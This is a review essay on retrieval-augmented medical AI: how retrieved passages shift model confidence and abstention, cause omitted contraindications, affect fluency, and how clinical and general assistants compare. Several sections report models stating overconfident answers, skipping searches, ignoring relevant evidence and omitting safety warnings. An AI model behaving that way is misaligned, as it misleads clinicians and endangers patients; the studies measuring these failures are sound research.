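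A source can also support a claim but be a poor basis for treatment. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about dietary supplements. Of the 3,081 links, 72.7% led to sources the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical websites. The researchers sorted links by type of site without checking each page. The "verified" 27.3% included Wikipedia and manufacturers' websites, so the share of links to good clinical evidence was probably lower.

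### How irrelevant passages affect confidence

Irrelevant passages can make a model's answer look better supported and also make the model more confident. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested the effect on confidence using 2,206 MedMCQA questions that came with written explanations of the answers. They put different passages in the prompt and recorded the probability the model assigned to its preferred option. The irrelevant passages were explanations of other questions.

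The paper reports average probabilities separately for right and wrong answers. The overall confidence in the table combines these averages with the accuracy. Here, the passages came before the question.

| Passages in the prompt | Phi-3.5 accuracy | Phi-3.5 confidence | Qwen2.5-72B accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 57% | 60.5% | 63% |
| The right explanation | 86.1% | 96% | 90.0% | 81% |
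| Three irrelevant passages | 51.8% | 85% | 45.7% | 66% |

Phi-3.5 was no more accurate with three irrelevant passages than without them, but its confidence rose by 28 points. Qwen's confidence hardly changed, while its accuracy fell by about 15 points. Both models ended up badly overconfident. A system that used these confidence scores to decide whether to search again would probably stop too early.

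Phi and Qwen were both more confident with the right explanation than with irrelevant passages, which gives some support to Ozaki and colleagues' conclusion that the models can tell whether a passage is relevant. But Phi was still far more confident with irrelevant passages than with none.

The results vary widely across the nine models, and some are hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59.0% to about 21% regardless of which passages were in the prompt. That is below the 25% expected from guessing and suggests a problem with the prompt format. The paper also repeats its MedMCQA probabilities in the table for a second dataset, PubMedQA. Those figures can't be right for PubMedQA, because some of the entropies are above 1.10, the maximum for a question with three options. The models are small or old by current standards, so the study shows that this failure can happen but not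 how common it is now.

Nguyen found a related problem when asking small models in advance whether they could answer a question. Showing Qwen2.5-7B only closely matching passages raised the AUROC of its self-assessment from 0.562 to 0.599, but adding weaker matches lowered it to 0.511. Here the weaker passages reduced the model's confidence on questions it could have answered, so irrelevant text can distort confidence in either direction.

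### Answering when the search found too little

A clinician asks whether a new migraine drug is safe during breastfeeding. The router allows one search, which finds only a study of the drug in pregnancy. The model then applies the pregnancy results to breastfeeding. The safe response is to search again or say that the evidence found does not answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to define "too little". Retrieved text is sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer to the question from it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. By this definition, the pregnancy study is relevant to the migraine question but insufficient. A system can judge sufficiency while it is running because the judgment doesn't require the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 difficult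 examples labelled by people.

The researchers tested models on general-knowledge questions with and without retrieved text. Retrieval made them less likely to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable because retrieval should let a model answer more questions. Gemini's 100% also looks more like a response to the prompt than a judgement about each question. But the models often gave wrong answers when the retrieved text was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text, even if insufficient, may make a model more confident.

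A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the text supplied the one step they were missing. The researchers therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency judgement and the answering model's confidence. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2% to 10%. A developer could use the same prediction to trigger another search, although the study did not test this.

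Retrieved text can be sufficient by this definition and still be wrong. If a page clearly gives an outdated dose, a sufficiency check would let the answer through. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The prompt told the models to abstain when the evidence was missing or misleading, but the study found that these instructions failed on misleading passages. The test is demanding because the rest of the prompt may not contradict the altered passage, so a model has to compare the passage with what it learned in training to detect the change.

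### Leaving out a contraindication

A clinician asks what to give a patient for an acute migraine. The router searches the literature but not the patient's record. It retrieves one passage, which recommends sumatriptan. The model repeats the recommendation and cites it correctly. The record lists angina, and sumatriptan is contraindicated in coronary artery disease, but the model's prompt contains neither fact.

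An answer can be dangerous because it omits a safety warning, even if every sentence in it is true, supported and suitably cautious. A test for false, unsupported or overconfident statements would not detect the omission. *LABEL* found that general medical prose mentions safety limits less often than benefits, so a search that returns only a few passages may well miss the warning.

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how models neglect evidence they have, though it examines models that check medical answers rather than write them. The answers came from MedExpert, a set of 540 questions and answers in which clinicians had marked errors about mental health and prenatal care. Software split the answers into claims and retrieved ten passages for each claim. A checking model then decided whether the passages supported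 the claim, refuted it, conflicted with one another or gave no evidence either way.

The researchers built a taxonomy of the errors at each step. Claude Opus 4.7 used it to label 281 written explanations from each of six checkers. On a sample of 60, its labels had an agreement score of 0.8 with human labels. The table shows how often three kinds of error occurred and how often an explanation had no error at any step.

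| Checker | Ignored relevant passages | Overreached | Used overconfident wording | No error at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.2% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.5% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 8.5% | 15.7% | 10.0% | 75% |
| MedGemma 27B | 13.5% | 14.2% | 9.6% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 22.1% | 15.3% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 20.6% | 18.1% | 11.7% | 64% |

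Overreach means drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify, such as treating a passage as a refutation when it doesn't contradict the claim. Overconfident wording expresses more certainty than the evidence warrants. Both were much more common than invention. The checkers used information absent from the passages in at most 2.8% of explanations, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen never did. A search for made-up facts would therefore miss most of these errors.

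The column for ignored passages is the best available guide to how often an answer will omit a relevant contraindication, because it covers cases where a model was given relevant text but left it out of its reasoning. However, those models were checking single claims, and a model writing an answer has to decide what to include, so it may ignore evidence at a different rate.

The retrieved passages often concerned the wrong patients. With the best of four retrievers, 56.5% of passages matched the exact subject of the claim, but only 27% matched its clinical scope, such as pregnant women or people with a particular condition. Most of the others were too broad or too narrow. Contraindications usually apply to specific groups, so general passages are likely to omit them. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages met the full criteria for high quality, which also covered trustworthiness and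 whether the passage settled the claim.

### Do checking models and clinicians notice?

A model that checks answers might catch a bad one before the clinician reads it. Huang and colleagues tested this on sentences that clinicians had reviewed twice. GPT-5.4 with the best retriever detected only 25.6% of the sentences with factual errors. When given more time to reason, it used eight times as many reasoning tokens but detected no more errors. Its detection rate fell to between 15% and 17% when it searched the web instead of the fixed corpus. Mistral Small 3 detected the most errors, 34.9%, but its explanations were sound least often, and the researchers attribute much of its success to luck.

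Clinicians disagreed about the errors too. The original reviewers had marked 225 sentences as factually wrong, but five clinicians who reviewed them again kept only 86 as factual errors. These clinicians could see the checking models' verdicts and reasoning, which may have led them to accept some sentences. They also reclassified 29 of the original errors as omissions. The benchmark counted those sentences as factually correct, so a model could ignore the missing information without losing marks.

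Judging whether a source supports a claim is hard even for careful readers. Jin and colleagues asked three people with biomedical training to judge 100 claims against article titles and abstracts. When they could choose support, contradiction or neither, each person matched the group's final decision on only 73 to 78 claims. In Wu and colleagues' study, the three doctors agreed with one another less often, on average, than GPT-4 agreed with their majority view.

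All these reviewers knew they were looking for errors and had the source in front of them. A doctor between appointments may have neither advantage. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands about how they check a model's output. The physicians described rereading it, comparing it with their own knowledge, relying on gut feeling and asking the model further questions. Some also looked at the references, which gave them "a sense of security".

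The interviews record what doctors say they do but don't measure how many errors they catch. The doctors' methods would work better on some of the four paths than on others. Gut feeling is little help with pitolisant if the doctor also learned the outdated age limit. Opening the reference would expose the problem with the antidepressant claim if the doctor read far enough to find who the trial excluded. It would not expose the sumatriptan error, because the reference supports the recommendation and the angina is in a record the system never searched.

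## Do answers lose fluency when evidence is added?

Fluent text is coherent and easy to read. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, asked raters to mark an answer down for misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt jumps between sentences. An answer can avoid all of these and still be vague, incomplete or false. Suppose a patient with diabetes asks how often to check her blood sugar. "As often as your doctor advises" is fluent and true but not specific, and it is incomplete if she also needs to know about laboratory tests. "Twice a day, whatever your treatment" is fluent and specific but false for many patients. Adding a sentence about how tiring the checks can be would make either reply more empathetic, but not more accurate.

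Software can only approximate fluency. Researchers often use perplexity, which treats text as fluent if a language model can predict its words well. But in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text that mostly repeated itself got one of the best scores. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that low perplexity did not predict factual accuracy. Readability formulas are even cruder because they measure only the length of words and sentences.

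### How retrieved passages can disturb an answer

Worledge and colleagues asked GPT-4 the blood sugar question and gave it excerpts from WebMD, a health website. One version of the answer consisted of nine quotations in a row, including one about putting a drop of blood on a test strip. A condensed version was four sentences long, but it still explained the finger prick, which the patient had not asked about, because the excerpts covered it.

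A model can also copy the wording of the passages it is given. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of reusing supplied text. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3 on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers. Faithfulness is the average of two automatic scores for how well the text supports the answer.

| Method | Faithfulness | Perplexity (lower is more predictable) |
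|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations | 73.9 | 23.3 |
| Copy whole sentences and reorder them | 92.3 | 27.6 |
| Draft, then revise with feedback from a reviewer model | 89.2 | 21.9 |

Copying whole sentences made answers more faithful but less fluent by this measure. Revising the draft kept most of the faithfulness and avoided the loss of fluency, but it required extra model calls.

Copied text may also fail to answer the question. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Bing Chat had the most accurate citations of the search engines tested but the lowest usefulness ratings. It often copied sentences from web pages, and some of those sentences had little to do with the question.

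Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 write several versions of each answer from the same quotations, ranging from direct quotation to free rewriting. Raters judged answers to 480 questions, some of which asked for medical advice. Fluency and perceived usefulness rose as the answers moved away from the sources' wording. On the medical questions, however, condensing the quotations made answers more useful, but rewording them did not. Those readers seem to have minded the excess material more than the borrowed phrasing. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably condense better.

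### The risk of a fluent direct answer

A direct answer has no passages to interrupt it, so it may read more smoothly than its evidence justifies. *When fluency outpaces provenance* warns that readers can mistake coherence and a confident tone for good evidence. Worledge and colleagues evaluated Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. Raters found its answers about as fluent and useful as the condensed ones, but its citations fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences.

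Readers notice some errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Still, 11% to 36% of them judged each inaccurate reply accurate. They also tended to find the chatbot confident whether its wording was firm or tentative, so hedged phrasing may do little to make readers more cautious. The researchers decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician, so the percentages are approximate.

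A warm tone can mislead readers in a similar way. A review of health chatbots, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that higher empathy ratings sometimes coincided with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

### A retrieval gate for mental-health questions

Someone who asks about their mental health may want comfort, an explanation and practical help in the same reply. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether retrieval improves such replies. The researchers further trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on counselling questions and answers. They kept this generator fixed and compared three policies: answer directly, always retrieve, and retrieve selectively.

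The corpus contained 40 public documents on coping strategies, safety, and conditions such as panic and depression. Software split them into 220-word passages, and keyword search returned the top three.

Under the selective policy, the model first writes a draft without evidence. The same model then reads the question and the draft and gives three scores from 1 to 5:

- information = how much the reply needs an explanation of the problem
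- coping = how much it needs practical guidance
- specificity = how vague the draft is, with a higher score for a vaguer draft

The system retrieves if any of these conditions holds:

- the question triggers a safety rule
- the larger of the information and coping scores is at least 4
- the average of all three scores is at least 3.25

The safety rule checks each question for fixed patterns that suggest self-harm, suicide, harm to others, abuse, an immediate crisis or an unsafe request about medication. Questions that match skip the scoring and always trigger a search of the safety documents.

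Suppose someone writes, "I keep having panic attacks on the bus. What can I do when one starts?" The draft answer is sympathetic, but its only advice is to stay calm. The model scores information at 2, coping at 4 and specificity at 3. The average of 3 is too low to trigger a search, but the coping score of 4 is high enough on its own, so the system searches the coping documents and writes a new answer with the three passages it finds. If the coping score had been 3, the average would have been 2.67 and the person would have received the draft. If the message had mentioned suicide, the system would have searched the safety documents whatever the scores.

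Because the scores are whole numbers, an average of 3.25 requires a total of at least 10. If information and coping are both below 4, the total can reach 10 only when specificity is 4 or 5. The averaging rule therefore adds only cases in which the model rates its own draft as vague. None of the three scores measures whether the draft is true, so a precise, well-written draft with an outdated fact could pass through the gate.

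### What the three policies changed

Oh and colleagues tested the policies on 100 real patient questions, with a language model as the judge. Ratings are out of 5.

| Policy | Overall quality | Empathy | Specificity | Flagged for medical advice | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.15 | 4.81 | 3.92 | 0% | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 4.12 | 4.78 | 3.97 | 1% | 100% |
| Selective | 4.17 | 4.83 | 3.96 | 0% | 9% |

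Differences of a few hundredths on 100 questions are weak evidence. The 0.03 gap in overall quality between answering directly and always retrieving amounts to about three rating points across all the questions, and the 1% flagged for medical advice is a single answer. The researchers reused the gate's drafts as the direct answers, so the selective and direct policies returned the same text for 91 questions, and any real difference between them comes from the other nine.

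The specificity scores also look like noise. When Oh and colleagues lowered the averaging threshold to 2.25, the system retrieved for 38% of questions, and specificity fell to 3.92, the same as with no retrieval. If evidence reliably made answers more specific, the score should have been between the scores at 9% and 100% retrieval.

The model mattered more than the policy. Before the extra training on counselling data, Gemma scored 4.39 for overall quality without retrieval, although the judge flagged 4% of its answers for medical advice.

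Stronger signs of harm came from 120 questions that experts had written to provoke six kinds of failure:

| Policy | Therapy-related failures | Unsupported assumptions | Average over six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Always retrieve | 40% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Selective | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |

Documents about coping techniques may encourage a model to recommend a technique to someone whose situation it barely knows. The selective policy avoided the extra failures, but it retrieved for only 7.5% of these questions. With the lower threshold, it retrieved for 43.3% of them, and the average failure rate rose to 4.2%. The numbers are small here too. If 20 questions tested each kind of failure, as the percentages suggest, always retrieving produced 11 failures and the other policies produced three each.

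Experts also compared answers to a few questions where safety or retrieval was an issue. They preferred the selective answer seven times, the answer with constant retrieval five times and the direct answer four times. They raised concerns about safety or professional boundaries for 10 selective answers, 12 answers with constant retrieval and 9 direct answers. The differences are too small to rank the policies, and selective retrieval did not appear safer than answering directly.

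Oh and colleagues also looked at the gate's scores on the test questions when setting the thresholds, which may favour the selective policy. The judge did not rate fluency separately, so the study shows more about tone and unwanted advice than about whether evidence made the answers read worse.

### How clinicians and patients rated answers with evidence

In several other medical studies, answers became clearer with retrieval. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with patients awaiting hip replacement. A doctor typed in each patient's questions and read the replies aloud. Twelve patients heard replies from ordinary GPT-4o, and another 12 heard replies that drew on the hospital's document of common questions.

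With the document, the average reply shrank from 283 words to 91. Surgeons' ratings rose from 3.80 to 4.81 out of 5 for clarity and from 3.35 to 4.96 for suitable length. The share of replies with false or misleading content fell from 38% to 10%. In the group with the document, patients were more satisfied with how they received information after using the chatbot than before. The other group's satisfaction did not clearly change.

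The study did not randomise patients, and each group asked its own questions. The prompt also restricted the chatbot to the hospital document, which may explain much of the brevity. Four of the five faulty replies in that group answered questions the document did not cover. The surgeons rated two of the five as alarming, compared with one of 15 in the other group, so a short, clear reply could still be dangerous when the document did not cover the question.

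*Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries* (Moureau, Davis and Hong, 2025) reports a similar result. Six blinded specialists rated ChatGPT's answers to ten common questions about pelvic floor disorders. When the model could search patient leaflets from a professional society, its median ratings for clarity, completeness and usefulness each rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, and the specialists preferred its answers in 81% of comparisons. The researchers drew the question topics from the same leaflets, so the search was unusually easy.

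Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, found a partial trade-off between completeness and readability. Across 150 test questions, retrieval raised experts' ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash for completeness from 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5. But its answers scored worse on a readability formula, which suggests they had become harder to read. The table covers the 100 routine questions about recovery from surgery.

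| Version of the model | US school grade needed to read it | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5 | 609 |
| Fine-tuned on postoperative answers | 11.5 | 123 |
| With retrieval | 12.2 | 137 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 10.5 | 181 |

Retrieval can't be the only reason the text became harder to read, because fine-tuning alone also raised the grade level, and the version with both was as readable as the original. The original model received only the question, while the others also received instructions on how to answer. A patient may well find a 137-word answer at a higher grade level easier to use than a 609-word answer at a lower one, but the readability formula doesn't measure ease of use. Ratings that mainly reflected coherence and relevance to the question hardly differed between versions.

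Hospital documents and patient leaflets already use language meant for patients, which probably helps. Searches of larger collections have done worse. Kim and colleagues found that conventional retrieval made answers less complete, and CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score on HealthBench's open-ended conversations. Empathy is the least studied of these qualities. Of the studies here, only Oh and colleagues' compared it directly, and it found a difference of 0.03, as judged by a language model.

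### Waiting for the answer

A search also delays the answer, but people don't always dislike waiting. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for general writing and advice tasks, and the software delayed the start of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, although the same model wrote them all. Many took the delay as a sign that the system was deliberating, though some became frustrated or doubted its reliability during long waits.

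Delay had the opposite effect in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025). People who talked with virtual characters found the slower ones less competent and less engaging, perhaps because a pause feels more awkward in conversation than on a page. Neither study tested clinicians, who may have a patient waiting. Tan and colleagues' result also suggests a risk for medical search tools, since readers may assume a slow answer was carefully researched even if the search found nothing useful.

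Oh and colleagues' gate searches for only 9% of questions, but this may save little time because the gate, like some other routers, needs a draft answer first. It also has to score most drafts before the person sees anything. The researchers did not report response times.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Most of the loss of fluency seems to come from poor passages and poor integration, not from evidence itself. Worledge and colleagues got both awkward and fluent answers from the same quotations, and Long and colleagues recovered fluency by revising the draft. In the hip-replacement and pelvic floor studies, evidence could make answers clearer when the source was short, relevant and written for patients. A developer whose system gives clumsy answers with retrieval should therefore try better passages and a rewriting step before retrieving less.

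A conflict between easy reading and easy checking is harder to avoid. In Worledge and colleagues' tests, people took more than 40% longer to check a sentence against its source when it reworded a quotation, even with nothing added or removed. Answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, with citations found afterwards, took about three times as long to check as direct quotations. A clinical tool could reduce this conflict by giving a short answer in plain words and showing the exact guideline sentence beside any dose or contraindication.

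## How do the assistants that clinicians use decide whether to search?

Clinicians often make the first routing decision themselves by choosing which assistant to open. In Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

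OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the assistant attached to the UpToDate medical reference, are presented as ways to search the medical literature. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have a search tool, but the model can answer without using it.

### Tools that promise to search

When OpenEvidence announced a $250 million funding round, it said its answers were linked to citations and drawn only from peer-reviewed literature. According to EMARKETER, the company also said in 2025 that the tool would not answer without concrete evidence. Taken literally, these statements mean that the tool always searches and declines to answer if the search fails. UpToDate Expert AI seems to have similar limits, since AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes both products as drawing only on clinical sources.

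Outsiders can't easily check how closely the products follow these policies. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that their architectures, underlying models and training are not public. Checking matters because the language model that writes the final answer could add a fact from its training, whatever the search returned. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, could not assess OpenEvidence's sources or the precision of its searches because logging in required a US healthcare provider's identification number.

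An assistant's citations give some indirect evidence of whether it searches. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts, an average of 33 per prompt. It confirmed none as fabricated, although three abstracts had attribution errors. So many real references suggest that OpenEvidence searches routinely, but the study did not test whether they supported the answers.

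Clinicians have some control over how long OpenEvidence works on an answer. In September 2026, the company released three models for general use, called Osler, Sackett and Snow. According to *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (van Weelie, 2026), the models differ in thinking time, and clinicians choose one to suit the time they have. TechTarget reports that Osler, the default, answers in under five seconds, while Sackett gives more extensive answers. Longer thinking doesn't necessarily mean more searching, because a model could use the extra time to reason about the same few passages.

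### Assistants that can choose not to search

Once search is switched on in a general assistant, the model decides when to use it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) cites OpenAI and Anthropic documentation suggesting that their models judge whether a search would improve the response. Kale expects this judgment to depend on how uncertain the model is and whether the question seems to need recent information. Kale tested the resulting behavior because outsiders can observe only that.

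The study first appeared in November 2025, and the experiments in its revised version date from August 2026. They cover four models, each with its maker's own search tool. The models could search at most twice per question, and the prompts did not tell them to search. The questions covered general knowledge, not medicine. Of these, 783 asked about facts from before the models' training cut-off, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, and 288 asked about facts that had changed since then, such as who currently holds a post.

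| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | Changed facts, search on | Changed facts, share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 93.9% |

Search raised accuracy on the older facts by 14 to 33 points, even though the models could in principle have learned every answer in training. The models also searched often. By Kale's counts, Haiku searched for 681 of the 783 questions, or 87%. These searches corrected 295 wrong answers and introduced 33 errors. In another 210 cases, Haiku was right both with and without search.

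The counts imply that the other three models searched for 77% to 84% of the older questions, but the counts for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 don't match the accuracy figures. According to the counts, GPT-5 got at least 418 questions wrong without search, whereas an accuracy of 75.5% would mean only about 192 wrong answers.

Every question about the changed facts needed a search, and the models answered incorrectly whenever they skipped it. GPT-5-mini skipped 36 searches, which accounted for about 40% of its errors. Sonnet 4.6 skipped 18, which accounted for about a fifth of its errors. Most of the remaining errors came from poorly written queries or from outdated and inadequate sources. When the search returned good evidence, the models usually used it correctly.

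Assistants may skip searches more often on clinical questions than on Kale's questions about changed facts, which contained cues such as "currently" or "as of now". The earlier question about a painkiller's maximum daily dose has no such cue.

A fixed routine did better than the built-in search tools. It ran a Google search for every question, had the same model summarize the top two results, and then asked for an answer. Accuracy on the changed facts rose to 85–91%, 19 to 25 points higher than with built-in search. The models had skipped at most 12.5% of searches, so searching every time can't explain the whole gain. The routine's queries or search engine must have helped too.

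Search was cheap in this study, at one US cent per call. That came to about one cent per question and two to three cents for each wrong answer it corrected on the older facts. These figures leave out the cost of the extra text the model has to read.

### What search did to stated confidence

Turning on search made the models' answers more accurate but their stated confidence less reliable. Kale measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On the older facts, this error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Sonnet 4.6. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for one of the two smaller models and from 0.14 to 0.26 for the other.

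Kale concludes that search made the models systematically overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't produce calibration errors this large. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search on, so reporting 100% confidence in every answer would have given it a calibration error of only 0.093. Either the models reported too little confidence in many right answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers from the accuracy figures.

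A developer who chose a confidence threshold with search off should test it again with search on, because the same stated confidence may then correspond to a different chance of being correct.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general and clinical assistants by Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at the hospital system NYU Langone Health. It used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench tasks, and 100 queries that doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

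| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The study can't show that retrieval made the clinical tools worse, because the products differ in their underlying models, instructions and writing style as well as in how they search. The clinical tools may, for example, use smaller models to answer faster. Isolating the effect of retrieval would have required running the same model with and without it.

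Dennstädt, Spichak and TechTarget don't say whether the general models could search. If they couldn't, direct answers from strong models beat two products that retrieve; otherwise, the study compared different ways of searching. Search would probably have made little difference on MedQA, because strong models already answer most of its questions correctly without it.

The ratings of real queries may also penalize tools for refusing to answer. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If reviewers gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, its other responses averaged about 3.7, higher than Gemini's overall score. A refusal is the right response when a tool's corpus doesn't contain the answer, but the clinician then has to look elsewhere.

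More seriously, the reviewers often commented that answers from OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview were incomplete and left out safety-relevant information, although safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. Kim and colleagues saw similar omissions with retrieval, but a short answer format could also cause them.

OpenEvidence objected strongly to the study. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company argued that general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench, which OpenAI created, rewards arbitrary points of style. The researchers added the real queries only after peer reviewers questioned the first two tests. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann told Spichak that the team had disclosed its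 relevant interests and stood by the results.

A second study, also from June 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all had web search available. Each system's score was its share of wins minus its share of losses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

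This doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either. The general models could search, but Kale's results show that models don't always use a search tool when they have one. GPT-5.5 also wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system got better accuracy ratings when its answer was longer.

OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was in source quality. Yet the physicians in this main analysis saw the text of the answers without the citations. Half of all ratings took 127 seconds or less, which leaves little time to read two answers, let alone check what they were based on. The lead may therefore reflect how well sourced the answers sounded.

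In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may ask a general assistant for help with reasoning or writing and ask OpenEvidence for evidence, so each set of questions could favor the kind of tool it came from. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because OpenEvidence also won on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used, while it lost badly on HealthBench in the NYU study. The studies also used different model versions and grading methods. The NYU team had a panel of AI models score the benchmark answers, whereas Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers.

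The second study also has a conflict of interest. OpenEvidence collected the data, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians, although none of the study's authors works for the company. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

### What clinicians ask

The largest study of clinicians' questions appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues used a language model to classify about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Treatment and management were much more common, at 33.1% of doctors' questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article written for Swiss doctors.

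This mix strengthens the case for retrieval, because treatment questions often depend on doses and guidelines that change. It is another reason not to tune a router on exam questions, many of which ask for a diagnosis.

Clinicians also often asked about subjects outside their own field. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the share ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. The emergency medicine figure may partly reflect how the study sorted topics, since emergency doctors routinely treat heart attacks and strokes. But a clinician working outside a familiar field is less likely to notice an outdated dose and has more need of a source to check.

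The study describes use and does not measure whether the answers were right or helped patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Patel and Jena also co-wrote the study in which OpenEvidence beat the general models. The questions come from one product, so they may overstate how often clinicians want evidence from AI assistants in general.

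### Can the clinician review the basis of the answer?

US regulation gives developers another reason to show evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exclusion. The January 29, 2026 version replaced one the FDA had issued earlier that month.

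To qualify, software has to meet four criteria. The fourth, which Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes, is that the software's maker intends health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a particular patient.

According to National Law Review, the FDA recommends several ways to make this possible. The software or its labeling should state the intended use, the intended patients and the medical information the software requires. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. For each recommendation it makes, the software should provide relevant information about the patient and make clear what is known and unknown.

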